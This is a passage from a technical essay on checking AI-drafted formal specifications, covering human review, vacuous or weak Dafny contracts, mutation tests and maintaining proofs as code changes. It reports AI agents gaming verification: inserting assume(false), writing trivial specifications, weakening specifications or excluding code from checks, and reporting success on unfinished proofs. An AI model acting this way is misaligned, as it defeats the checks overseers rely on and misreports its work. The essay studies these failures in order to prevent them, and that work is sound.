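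Careful expert review does find many errors. Wang and colleagues had experts review 300 programming problems and also tried to prove theorems about them. Together, the two methods found faulty specifications in 14 problems. Reviewers found 12, proof attempts found 5, and both found 3 of the same ones. If the methods miss errors independently, the estimated total is 12 × 5 / 3 = 20, of which reviewers found 60%. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, but two of the errors certainly passed review.

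### Examples to accept or reject

People can often judge a concrete case more easily than a formula. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single 2 and gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and gives 1, 3, 4. The user only has to say which result is right.

TiCoder, which Lahiri and others first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), asks such questions automatically:

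1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the user's request.
2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the test is right.
4. It discards the programs that disagree with the answer, and then asks about another test.

The system counts the programs that pass and fail each test, then scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. If five of ten programs pass, the score is 5/5 = 1, and either answer from the user eliminates five programs. If nine pass, the score is 1/9, and the answer will probably eliminate only one. Users can also reply that the program's behaviour is undefined for that input, which helps determine the precondition.

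Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. According to Lahiri, the share of AI-written programs that the programmers judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%, and they found the work less mentally demanding. This is the largest improvement in any of these studies, but the group was small and judged ordinary Python programs, not formal specifications. In a larger test, accuracy rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions, but a correct program answered the questions in place of a user, so the answers were always right.

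The same approach can work on specifications. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels sequences of events as acceptable or not, and each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. If each question halved the candidates, 20 answers would be enough to pick one formula out of a million.

Tools need to offer these examples because people may not think of them. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided a postcondition was wrong, they used an example on which it failed. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it.

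But the examples come from differences between the candidate specifications. If every candidate limits refunds to the price paid and none mentions vouchers, the user will not be asked about vouchers. The user's answers also cover only the cases they have seen, so several specifications may fit all the answers.

### Translation back into English

A model can also translate the formal specification into English so that the user can compare it with the original request. But the translation may describe the intended specification instead of the actual one. If the model has just read "sort a list", it may translate a specification that requires only ordered output as "the list is sorted", which hides the missing requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input.

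Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, avoid this by hiding the request from the translating model. One of their examples is a function that should remove the front element of an array. Its Dafny contract is:

```dafny
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

The translating model wrote that the result contains every element except the last. A second model compared this description with the request and found that the contract specified removing an element from the wrong end.

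Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. When they let the translating model see the request, the share of wrong statements that the second model caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points. This is direct evidence that a translation can mask errors in the formal statement.

The two-step method, which hides the request, was 4.2 to 6.0 points more accurate than a single model that received both texts and the same checklist, when accuracy on right and wrong statements is averaged. Most of that gain came from fewer false alarms. On Lean statements, the two-step method caught 88% of the wrong ones, while the single model caught 96%. The overall advantage also nearly vanished with the strongest model tested, though only in a version of the method that also showed the second model the formal statement.

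English can also be too vague to reveal an error. "The numbers are in increasing order" could describe either `<` or `≤`, and "removes duplicates" fits both readings of Lahiri's request. Some systems translate the English back into a formula and check that it is equivalent to the original. But *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that the two formulas can be equivalent and still miss the meaning of the original request. If the model consistently takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy, the formulas will match even if the user meant the other reading.

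In claimcheck, a model makes the comparison. The evidence that English helps people is weak. Siu and colleagues showed some of the rules as indented English text and others as formulas or decision trees. Participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it. Kaufman and colleagues found that English comments didn't help overall, even when they matched the postcondition exactly. When a comment left out part of the postcondition, accuracy was 54%, against 63% with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but people were clearly more confident with the incomplete comments.

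In both experiments, people who read English either could also see the formula or had no separate request to compare it with. Neither experiment had people compare a request with a blind translation alone. That arrangement worked best for the models, so it is worth testing with people.

### Side-by-side display

Succinct, a company that makes cryptographic software, used Claude to check about 30 pages of new arguments for VEIL, a tool that lets one computer prove a fact to another without revealing anything else (Dalal, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*). Claude wrote the definitions, theorem statements and proofs in Lean. People reviewed the definitions and statements, which can run to a thousand lines for a full protocol.

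Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there is". The effect is easy to see with whole numbers:

```lean
∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, m > n   -- true: every number has a larger one
∃ m : Nat, ∀ n : Nat, m > n   -- false: one number is larger than all
```

A reader can easily miss the difference in the middle of a long definition. Another error gave the imagined attacker less information than a real one would have, which made the security claim too weak.

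The team then had Claude build a web page that showed each theorem in English next to the Lean version. Dalal reports that they found most of these problems only after they had the page, though there was no comparison group and they had also spent more time looking by then. In Kaufman and colleagues' interviews, programmers did well when they could match each part of a description to a part of the postcondition, which suggests why the page could help. The SymCrypt team makes such matching easier by transcribing standards line by line.

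Clearer notation may help too. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports that people understood robot tasks faster and more accurately when the logic was divided into levels. The researchers excluded participants who scored badly, so the result applies only to people who already understood the basics.

### Running the specification

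If the specification or the program built from it can run, people can compare its results with answers they already trust. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) shows how much this can add to reading the specification. In that project, AI agents wrote the specifications, programs and proofs for encryption and other security software, and a person only directed and reviewed the work. The agents used SPARK, a version of the Ada language that a verifier can check.

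The verifier accepted all 49,280 conditions it had to check, but some of the software was still wrong. In FrodoKEM, the agent always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right only for the smallest of FrodoKEM's several sizes. The official test cases for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

Another agent-written program used SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard requires each key to be derived from four values in a fixed order, but the agent swapped two of them. The opening exchange still worked because it didn't depend on those keys. The fault appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. The formal specification didn't include the order, so no proof covered it.

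These checks worked because the answers came from someone other than the agent. Philipp warns that an agent that writes the code and the tests can make the same wrong assumption in both. The shop has no official test cases, so the owner would first have to work out the right refunds for some sample purchases.

Human review caught a problem these tests would have missed. An agent that couldn't finish a proof told the verifier to assume the result and then reported success. Philipp banned this, but the agent later excluded pieces of code from verification instead.

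### The case for writing and the case for approving

Someone can approve a drafted refund rule without realising that the model has decided what happens to vouchers. They would have had to make that decision themselves to write the complete formula. Dalal recommends writing the definitions and theorem statements by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model. Claude's definitions were cluttered, and it could not find a good way to express the idea of an interactive protocol, so people designed that part themselves.

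The main arguments for approval are speed and scope. Succinct's project took people one to two times as long as writing the original paper, whereas formalising a proof by hand often takes ten times as long. Philipp spent about six hours supervising the FrodoKEM work, while a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. When drafts take this little of people's time, they can have specifications for software that nobody would otherwise have time to specify.

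However, the agents in both projects also wrote the proofs, so we can't tell how much time people saved by not writing the specifications. At Succinct, most of the human work went into the definitions and statements even though Claude drafted them, and they needed dozens of revisions. Philipp's FrodoKEM proof showed only that the program wouldn't crash or misuse memory, so reviewing a complete specification of what the program should compute would probably have taken longer.

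The error rates don't show whether approving a draft is more reliable than writing a specification, either. If people approved drafts as accurately as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study, and 44% of the drafts were faulty, 35% of the approved specifications would be faulty. Participants in Greenman and colleagues' study made errors in 28 to 47% of the formulas they wrote. But the 35% figure combines data on Python postconditions with data from bug reports, and the 28 to 47% range comes from short exercises in temporal logic.

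People can also write down the decisions and a few expected results before they see the draft, and then compare the two. They still get the benefit of making the decisions themselves, but they don't have to write the formulas. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, people and models often wrote successful specifications for different problems, which suggests that each could catch some of the other's failures.

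### What a direct comparison would need

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) comes close to a direct comparison. Seven master's students, who had used Dafny for six weeks, each attempted three tasks by hand and three with an AI tool. With the tool, they succeeded more often and worked faster. But the tasks came with tests that only a correct specification would pass, so the students didn't have to judge whether a draft was right.

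A better experiment would give all participants the same informal requests and randomly assign each person to write specifications or approve drafts. The drafts should come from current models, since Kaufman and colleagues' postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some drafts should be correct and others contain known faults, including missing requirements, the faults that matter most for verified code. Participants shouldn't know how many drafts are faulty. Researchers would measure the time participants took and the errors left in the final specifications, because confidence and ratings are poor guides to either.

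*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes two safeguards for an experiment that compares how easily people and models read Lean and another formal language. Each pair of specifications comes with a question that the specifications don't answer, and one specification contains a deliberately wrong clause. Both safeguards catch readers who answer from what they expect instead of what is written.

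The experiment would also have to be much larger than most of these studies. If writers left errors in 20% of specifications and approvers in 30%, researchers would need about 290 specifications from each group to detect the difference reliably. At least some of the requests should come from the participants' own work, because only then do they have their own intent to compare with the draft.

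## Catching specifications that are too weak or vacuous

People who read a specification often miss what it leaves out, so they need ways to test it too. These tests check whether the specification allows behaviour it should rule out. A bank transfer is a good example because most people know roughly what it should do.

### How a valid proof can say almost nothing

The program takes the payer's balance, the payee's balance and an amount, and returns the two new balances. Here it is in Dafny with a suitable contract:

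```dafny
method Transfer(payer: nat, payee: nat, amount: nat)
    returns (newPayer: nat, newPayee: nat)
  requires amount <= payer
  ensures newPayer == payer - amount
  ensures newPayee == payee + amount
{
  newPayer := payer - amount;
  newPayee := payee + amount;
}
```

Suppose the bank has a written rule that it refuses a transfer if the payer's balance is less than the amount. Someone copies this rule into the contract as a precondition and forgets to reverse it:

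```dafny
  requires amount <= payer
  requires payer < amount    // copied from the refusal rule
```

No amount can meet both conditions. Dafny now accepts any program, including one that empties the payer's account and gives the payee a million:

```dafny
{ newPayer, newPayee := 0, 1000000; }
```

A proof has to show that *Q*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) holds for every input *x* that satisfies *P*. If no input satisfies *P*, there is nothing to show, whatever *f* and *Q* are. Verifying the code that calls the transfer would expose the mistake, because Dafny requires a proof that the preconditions hold at each call, but unverified code can call it without such a proof.

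A contract can also have sensible preconditions and a postcondition that says too little. Suppose the only postcondition is that no money appears or disappears:

```dafny
  ensures newPayer + newPayee == payer + payee
```

A program that returns both balances unchanged satisfies this. People prove properties of this kind about real software. For example, RareSkills, a site that teaches blockchain programming, shows how to prove that a digital token's total supply always equals the sum of everyone's balances. This property is useful to prove, but it would also hold for a token that nobody could send.

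The fault is harder to see when it is inside a definition. Here the contract has a single postcondition, `ensures Moved(payer, payee, amount, newPayer, newPayee)`, which looks right to anyone who doesn't look up `Moved`:

```dafny
predicate Moved(payer: nat, payee: nat, amount: nat,
                newPayer: nat, newPayee: nat)
{
  payer - newPayer == amount ==> newPayee - payee == amount
}
```

The author meant to write `&&`, which requires that the payer loses the amount and the payee gains it. With `==>`, the definition requires only that *if* the payer loses the amount, the payee gains it. A program that does nothing satisfies this, because the payer loses nothing.

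In January 2022 a fault of this general kind was discovered at Notional Finance, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains that part of the specification for its verified program was vacuous, so the proof would pass even for a faulty program, and that manual inspection had missed this. The program counted some customers' collateral twice. According to Immunefi's *Notional Double Counting Free Collateral Bugfix Review*, the person who reported the double counting showed on a local copy of the blockchain that a user could have taken all 26.2 million DAI in one market. DAI is a digital currency that tracks the US dollar.

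### Why models end up in these gaps

When developers reward a model for passing the verifier, an empty proof earns as much as a real one and is usually much easier to find. The model can learn to exploit gaps in the specification without intending to cheat. Suppose 99 of every 100 attempts are honest and a tenth of those succeed, while the remaining attempt happens on a gap that always works. That gives 9.9 honest successes for every 1 that uses the gap, so about 9% of accepted solutions use it. If each new version of the model imitates the accepted solutions in those proportions, the odds in favour of using the gap rise tenfold each round, and the share of attempts that use it goes from 1% to 9%, then to 50% and 91%.

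*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to translate Dafny programs into Verus. The model wrote the specification, the program and the proof. Translations that the verifier accepted became examples in the model's later prompts, so a successful trick could spread without any retraining. In a run on 100 programs without safeguards, the model first used `assume(false)`, which makes the verifier accept anything, in one program, and soon used it in all of them. When the researchers ruled that out, the model wrote trivial specifications or used obscure debugging statements, such as one that allows infinite loops.

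Aggarwal and colleagues therefore put every translation through three filters before using it as an example:

- A list of rules rejects known tricks by searching the text for them. It covers `assume(false)`, an instruction that makes the verifier skip a function, and trivial preconditions.
- A model compares the translation with the Dafny original several times, and the system rejects the translation if enough of the comparisons find a mismatch.
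- Another prompt asks the model to satisfy the new specification with a simple and often useless program, such as one that returns an empty array. If any of 32 attempts passes the verifier, the system discards the translation.

About 45% of the 562 Dafny programs got a translation that passed the verifier and the filters. The system saved 579 useless programs that had satisfied a specification and used them as prompts for later attacks. Text searches catch only tricks that someone has already listed. The other two filters depend on the same model that wrote the translations, so they may miss a gap that the model missed when translating.

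Newer models still take such shortcuts, as the SymCrypt and CompCert4Lean teams found.

Benchmark specifications can also be too weak. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a May 2026 post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, reports that 10% of the specifications tested from leading benchmarks for verified code were weak. A model trained on such tasks can earn rewards for programs that don't do what they should.

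### Checking the precondition and a few results

The quickest check for contradictory preconditions is to look for an input that satisfies them all. A payer with 100 who sends 30 satisfies those of the original contract, but no input satisfies those of the contradictory one. A verifier can also check by trying to prove `false` from the preconditions alone, which succeeds only if they contradict each other. Certora's *Common Pitfalls* gives an example of a rule that requires a number to differ from itself and then asserts `false`. Certora's verifier proves the rule, and the company offers an option that checks for such cases.

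A precondition can accept one suitable input and still reject others it should accept. For example, `requires amount == payer` accepts a payment of 100 from a balance of 100, but it only lets customers send their whole balance. People should therefore try ordinary inputs as well as extreme ones, such as sending nothing and sending everything.

This check doesn't cover "if" conditions inside a postcondition, like the one in `Moved`. Hardware engineers have long known this problem. For example, a chip that never sends a request satisfies the rule "every request eventually gets a reply". A tool can detect this by checking whether the "if" part is ever true in the system under test. For the transfer program that does nothing, the "if" part of `Moved` is true only when the amount is zero, which reveals the fault. But it is always true for the correct program, so the check wouldn't reveal the typing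 mistake in `Moved` until it was run on a bad program that passes because of the mistake.

People can also test the contract on results they already know. If a payer has 100, a payee has 50 and the amount is 30, the contract should accept 70 and 80 and reject 100 and 50. Goldweber and colleagues write such tests as small proofs in Dafny:

```dafny
lemma RejectsDoingNothing()
  ensures !Moved(100, 50, 30, 100, 50)
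{ }
```

The sign `!` means "not". Dafny can't prove this, but a failed proof might only mean that Dafny needs more help. Goldweber and colleagues advise removing the `!` and trying again. Here the new proof succeeds, so the contract definitely accepts a transfer in which no money moves.

They wrote 70 of these tests for five small programs of their own. Only 21 needed extra proof steps, fewer than two lines each on average. In one experiment, they ran 21 tests against ten faulty contracts for a sorting program. Some faults got past every test that checked for bad results, and others got past every test that checked for good ones, so people need both kinds.

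The tests cover only the cases that someone chooses. Sending the whole 100 is a poor test of the transfer, because a program that always moves the payer's entire balance would also give the right answer. Software can choose cases at random instead, which Donaldson recommends for specifications in general. Proofs and Intuitions uses one such method, property-based testing, and describes it as a low-effort alternative to proofs.

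### Altered programs and altered specifications

If the new software replaces a program with a known fault, the old program should fail the new contract. Suppose the bank's old program sometimes credited the payee without charging the payer. `Moved` would accept that program, so it can't be the right specification for the repair. The contract that only requires the total to be preserved would reject it, but would still accept a program that does nothing. This check therefore covers only the known fault, and it can't be used for completely new software, which has no old program to test.

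Mutation tests extend the idea by deliberately making wrong programs. The table below shows four altered versions of the transfer program, with their results when the balances are 100 and 50 and the amount is 30. In the last three columns, "accepts" means the program satisfies the contract for every permitted input.

| Program | Result | Only preserves the total | `Moved`, with `==>` | Original contract |
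|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70, 80 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Does nothing | 100, 50 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Moves the payer's whole balance | 0, 150 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Credits the payee without charging the payer | 100, 80 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Charges the payer without crediting the payee | 70, 50 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The contract with contradictory preconditions would accept all five. Combining the two weak contracts would still let a program do nothing or move the whole balance.

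Lahiri scores specifications by the share of altered results they reject. On these four results, the contract that preserves the total scores 50%, `Moved` scores 25% and the original contract scores 100%. Lahiri points out that a high score means little if the alterations are unlike the mistakes people and models make. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* creates wrong results by altering one operator in a correct program and keeping the cases where the result changes.

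An altered program may also pass because it is still correct, as when someone rewrites the last line of the transfer as `newPayee := payer + payee - newPayer`. If an altered program fails to verify, the verifier may have failed to find a proof that exists. To be sure that the program violates the contract, people need an input for which the program's result breaks a postcondition.

Goldweber and colleagues alter the specification and leave the program alone. Their tool works like this:

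1. It changes one operator, name or constant in the specification.
2. It discards the new version if that is equivalent to the old one or weaker, since the program would satisfy it anyway.
3. It discards any version that has become vacuous.
4. It runs the whole proof again. If the proof still passes, the program satisfies a stricter specification than the one its authors wrote, and a person decides whether they meant the stricter one.

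One possible change to `Moved` replaces `==>` with `&&`. The result is stricter, and the correct program satisfies it, so the tool would show its user the correction that the definition needs. Small changes like this wouldn't help with the contract that only preserves the total, because no single one would add the missing requirement. Altering the program works better for that contract, as the table shows.

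Goldweber and colleagues also have a simpler tool that looks for inputs and outputs that a contract's postconditions never mention. It issues a strong warning if they mention no inputs, as when a sorting contract requires only that the output be in order. The contract that preserves the total would trigger the tool's mildest warning because it never mentions `amount`. The tool is fast because it doesn't run a proof, but it can't determine whether a postcondition that does mention `amount` constrains it correctly.

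### An adversary and expected consequences

A person or model can also attack the specification by looking for a wrong program that satisfies it. Aggarwal and colleagues' last filter does this, and the agents that wrote the reference specifications in *SWE-PROOF* faced similar attacks. An adversary can try programs that no small alteration would produce. Given the contract that requires the total to stay the same, it might write a transfer that moves money from the payee to the payer whenever the payee has enough.

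When an attack succeeds, people only have to judge whether the program is really wrong. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the contract may be good or the adversary may have failed to find a wrong program and prove that it meets the contract. Models that attack specifications should therefore be at least as capable as the models that will write the code, which may otherwise find gaps that the attackers missed.

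Finally, people can write down statements that ought to follow from the contract and try to prove them without looking at the program. Three such statements for the transfer are:

- the total stays the same
- the payee never ends up with less than before
- sending 30 and then sending it back restores both balances

All three follow from the original contract. For instance, the new total is (payer − amount) + (payee + amount), which equals payer + payee. The second statement doesn't follow from the contract that only requires the total to stay the same, which would allow a result of 150 and 0. Trying to prove the statement would reveal that this contract doesn't specify which way the money moves.

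AWS's authorisation team checked its specification in this way. People still have to think of the statements, but they don't also have to think of a wrong program. The method is misleading if the preconditions are contradictory, because every statement then follows from them, including the ones above. People should therefore check the preconditions first.

### What the checks have found

Beer and colleagues reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first ran a verifier on a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the design's surroundings. "Always" was probably too strong, since *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes that later studies found vacuous results which the people doing the verification didn't consider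 a problem. The 20% figure describes first runs on hardware designs, so it isn't an estimate for finished software, but it does show that vacuous specifications were common enough in early drafts to make a routine check worthwhile.

More recently, Goldweber and colleagues tried their tools on 14 software specifications written in Dafny, six of which came from real, verified systems. They found ten faults, with at least one in each of the six systems, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten.

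| What gave the first clue | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for inputs and outputs the contract doesn't constrain | 5 | An AWS encryption function could return a single zero byte for every message |
| Proofs about particular cases | 3 | An imagined attacker could forge messages that seemed to come from honest computers |
| Altering the specification | 2 | A file server could answer every write request with an error |

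The AWS encryption function itself appeared correct, as did the programs behind the other four faults in the first row. The gaps in their specifications had not harmed anyone, but they could have let an incorrect program pass verification. Such gaps matter more when an AI writes the program, because a careful human author often does the right thing even where the specification doesn't require it.

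The forged messages come from QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Its specification includes a model of what a malicious computer can do. The model allowed too much forgery, but it also stopped the attacker from passing on signatures received in certain kinds of message, which a real attacker could easily do. When Goldweber and colleagues lifted that restriction, the proof of the protocol's main safety property failed, and they constructed an attack that violated the property. The original proof had passed because the two faults cancelled out.

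The number of false alarms was manageable. Of 61 altered specifications that survived the tool's filters, 13 pointed to a weakness that was intentional. Altering the specifications of the two largest systems took between 80 minutes and just over three hours per run on a cluster of 21 servers. A person took one to two hours to find the file server's fault, which the developers already knew about. A full set of test proofs for a large system took up to several days.

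The ten faults are good evidence that such checks find real problems in specifications that experts have written and used. The share of faults that the checks find is unknown, because nobody knows how many remain. The people who built the tools also ran them, and others might need longer to understand the results.

Simple checks have caught mistakes by human reviewers too. Lahiri reports that testing specifications against altered results exposed three that reviewers had labelled wrongly and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

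### A requirement nobody thought of

Suppose the original transfer contract has passed all these checks, and a customer sends 30 from an account to itself. The surrounding code reads the account's balance of 100 as both the payer's and the payee's balance. The transfer correctly returns 70 and 130. The code saves 70, then overwrites it with 130, so the customer gains 30. None of the checks would have found this error, because the contract describes two balances and doesn't mention accounts.

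A broader specification could prevent it. If the specification requires the sum of all the bank's balances to stay the same, as in the token example, the proof for the surrounding code will fail. But a customer could still pay twice by accident. If their phone loses its connection just after sending a payment and the app sends the request again, the bank makes two transfers, each of which satisfies the contract and leaves the sum of the balances unchanged.

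The checks compare the specification with something else, such as a known result, a program or an expected consequence. If none of these covers repeated requests, the checks can't test what the specification says about them.

Sometimes a program meets a requirement that its specification omits, as IronFleet does by discarding repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues exposed that gap by disabling the code that discards them, which was possible only because the developers had written it. An AI writing the bank's software from the specification alone would have no reason to include such code, so a mutation test would have nothing to disable.

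## Changing a specification after the code is verified

Sooner or later the bank will learn that some customers have paid twice, and someone will add a rule about repeated requests. By then, the transfer program already has a proof. How much work the bank has to repeat depends on what changes:

- The code changes and the specification stays the same. For example, programmers make the transfer faster, but it must still move the same money. The new program needs a new proof, but nobody has to read a new specification.
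- The requirement changes, as with repeated payments. People change the specification first, and the program and proof have to follow.
- The tools change. A new version of the verifier no longer accepts the old proof, or someone corrects the model of the processor. The program and its requirements are the same as before, but the proof needs repair.

Such changes can also cause failures, as the HSE incidents showed.

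### What changes cost the seL4 team

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives the seL4 team's detailed effort figures from before AI agents could write proofs. It reports effort as the time one person would need working full time.

| Change to the kernel | Designing and writing it | Updating the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisations | About 1 day each | 2–3 days each |
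| A system call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | About a week or less |
| A fast route for common messages | Not reported | 5 months |
| A new scheduling method | Not reported | 9 months |
| Reply capabilities | Not reported | About 1 year |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several months | 1.5–2 years |

The amount of code affected by a change was a poor predictor of the proof effort. In seL4, a capability is a token that lets a program use something, and a reply capability lets it answer one message. Adding reply capabilities affected less than 5% of the code but took about 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel creates reply capabilities on the fly and deletes them right after use, whereas the old proofs relied on strict limits on when the kernel could create or delete capabilities. Some invariants were no longer true, so the team had to change them and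 prove them again for the whole kernel. The work on interrupts and page tables changed 12% of the existing code and added 37%, but it needed only minor adjustments to existing invariants and took 32% of the original effort.

Changing an invariant takes a lot of work because every operation has to preserve it. If a kernel has 50 operations, adding one invariant requires 50 proofs, even if only one operation made it necessary.

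The team also had to change the specification, but hardly any code, to prove confidentiality, which means that one program can't learn another's secrets. The original specification allowed several results in some situations, so a kernel could have met it while choosing between those results based on a secret. Removing this freedom and updating the proofs took 18.5 person-months, compared with about four to write the original specification.

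Changing a specification after the code is verified may take more work as the specification grows. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large projects suggesting that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved. Doubling the size of the statement would then quadruple the size of the proof.

These figures are limited evidence about maintenance. The two changes that took the most work in the table came before the team finished the correctness proof in July 2009. The team also chose its changes carefully. Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list that they tried to pick changes that suited the way seL4 works, and he called predicting the work needed for a new proof "a bit of a black art". Some features waited on an experimental branch without a proof. The verified version of the fast message route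 took 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version. The figures therefore leave out the work needed for improvements that users had to wait for. However, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, a frequent reason for changing ordinary software.

Teams that verify someone else's product also have to decide how often to take in changes. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) describes the Verisoft XT project, which at first applied every change in the production code and lost time for verification as a result. The alternative was to freeze one version and adapt the proof in one big step at the end, but until then the proof would apply only to an old version of the product.

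### How AI agents have changed the cost of repair

AI agents can now do much of this repair in hours. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so even a small edit can move addresses and break proofs throughout the project.

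Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times during the work and could time 25 of the updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. Together, the 25 updates took 39.5 hours, or 1.8% of the project's agent time. They doubt that human experts would have been willing to repair all the proofs every time someone recompiled the kernel.

The slowest update took 12.2 hours. A new check in the C code required a change to the specification, but most of the kernel's addresses also moved, and the timing doesn't show how much each change contributed. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the project because many other files depended on them. When they strengthened their descriptions of the system calls, each round took about an hour and problems emerged one at a time. Asking several agents to criticise a plan before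 anyone carried it out reduced the number of rounds.

They also updated the processor model three times, which took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours of agent time. The longest update fixed an error in how the model handled page tables, but it also included other changes.

All this happened within 102 days, while the proofs were still new. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026), published by the software company AdaCore, describes the repair of an older proof. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved that some SPARK code for copying memory was correct. The code was still correct, but the proof no longer passed in the latest version of the prover. New versions of a prover search for proofs differently, which makes some easier to find and others harder. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and kept putting it off. After some discussion of strategy, an AI agent finished it in about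 an hour. Ochem then had the agent simplify the proof, which allowed the prover's time limit to be cut from 600 seconds to 120.

This is a vendor's first-hand report of one case. Ochem is AdaCore's chief product officer, and the "several days" is an estimate for work that nobody did. The agent had an easier job than usual because the code already contained much of the reasoning. Ochem doesn't say whether the agent left the contracts unchanged, which matters because weakening a contract would also have made the proof succeed. The agent's edits are public, so other people can check.

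Proofs that rely on an automated solver can also break when the code changes. The Lean slides report that minor edits broke proofs that used z3. They also report that SymCrypt's engineers keep adding optimisations for particular processors and that the Lean proofs adapt to the rewritten code. The published standards for the algorithms stay the same, so these changes shouldn't require people to review the specification again.

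### A banking study in which the code grew

A new requirement may also leave the most important property unchanged. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) specified bank transfers in English with some mathematics, and ChatGPT generated a Python simulation from the text. The main property was that the total held in all accounts never changes. When Farchi added scheduled and recurring transfers, the specification gained a clock and a list of planned transfers, and the program grew from 106 lines to 265, but the main property stayed the same.

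The property and the main argument in its proof, that a transfer subtracts and adds the same amount, stayed the same. Adding a payment to the list changes no balance, and when the payment falls due, it is an ordinary transfer. Only a new operation that changes balances differently would need a new argument. Farchi notes that fees or interest would require a different statement.

However, the study doesn't prove that the code meets the specification, as Farchi acknowledges. The proof covers only the specification, so it would still hold even if the longer program were wrong. The evidence about the code came from running it, checking the total before and after each transfer, and reading the logs. Farchi was also the only person who judged the results.

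The property that survived is also weak. When ChatGPT later rewrote the specification in a formal notation, it left out the condition that the paying account must belong to the user named as the payer. The proof didn't reveal the omission, because taking money from the wrong person leaves the total unchanged. Farchi found it by reading the result.

No proof checker tested the argument either. ChatGPT wrote it in ordinary mathematics, and Farchi read it. The argument assumes that the two accounts in a transfer are different, which the specification does not require, so it misses the earlier case of a customer who pays from an account into itself. A checker would not have accepted the proof until someone had dealt with this case.

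### When an agent edits the specification

If a proof fails after a change, an agent can repair the program or the proof, or it can edit the specification until the proof goes through. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes two such edits, weakening a postcondition and strengthening a precondition.

Suppose the bank's programmers speed up the transfer by storing balances, in cents, as 32-bit numbers. These can't exceed 4,294,967,295. The original contract has no upper limit, so the proof fails. An agent could rescue it with one line:

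```dafny
  requires amount <= payer
  requires payee + amount < 4294967296   // added by the agent
```

With this condition, the contract no longer covers any transfer that would bring the payee's balance to $42,949,672.96 or more, so in those cases a program could wipe out the account without violating the contract. The condition might be acceptable if every caller checks the limit first, but the bank has to decide that. The one-gibibyte limit in the zlib theorem came about in a similar way.

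Kaashoek and Zeldovich at first kept each function's specification, definitions and proof in a single file. Agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, or redefined terms so that postconditions became less useful or even vacuous. The researchers then put specifications and proofs in separate files, which made it clear which files an agent should leave alone. They call this highly effective but don't report how often agents edited specifications before or after the change.

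Separate files don't reveal a specification that was wrong from the start. Towards the end of the xv6 project, the theorem about surviving power failures was vacuous because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, instead of keeping what it held when the power failed. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished.

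### A procedure for specification changes

People can keep control of the specification by following five steps:

1. Put the specification in separate files, name a person who owns them, and give the agents that write programs and proofs read-only access.
2. Tell an agent that gets stuck to report the problem and propose a change, without making it.
3. Have the owner review every change, including changes to definitions that the specification uses.
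4. Before approving a change, write down in plain language which programs it newly allows and which it newly forbids.
5. Repeat the checks for weak and vacuous specifications.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* proposes much the same protection, with read-only specification files and automatic checks before human review, but only as an untested design.

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) shows how the second step can work. The project verified parts of liblzma, a C library for compressed files. One proof got stuck because it required a value called `Copy` to be different from itself. The agent explained why the current invariant didn't exclude this case, argued from the C code that the case could never arise, and proposed a stronger invariant. The specification's owner accepted the proposal. The stronger invariant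 then had to be proved at nine places in the program. The extra precondition in the bank's contract is riskier, because it doesn't have to be proved of the program and gives the program more freedom.

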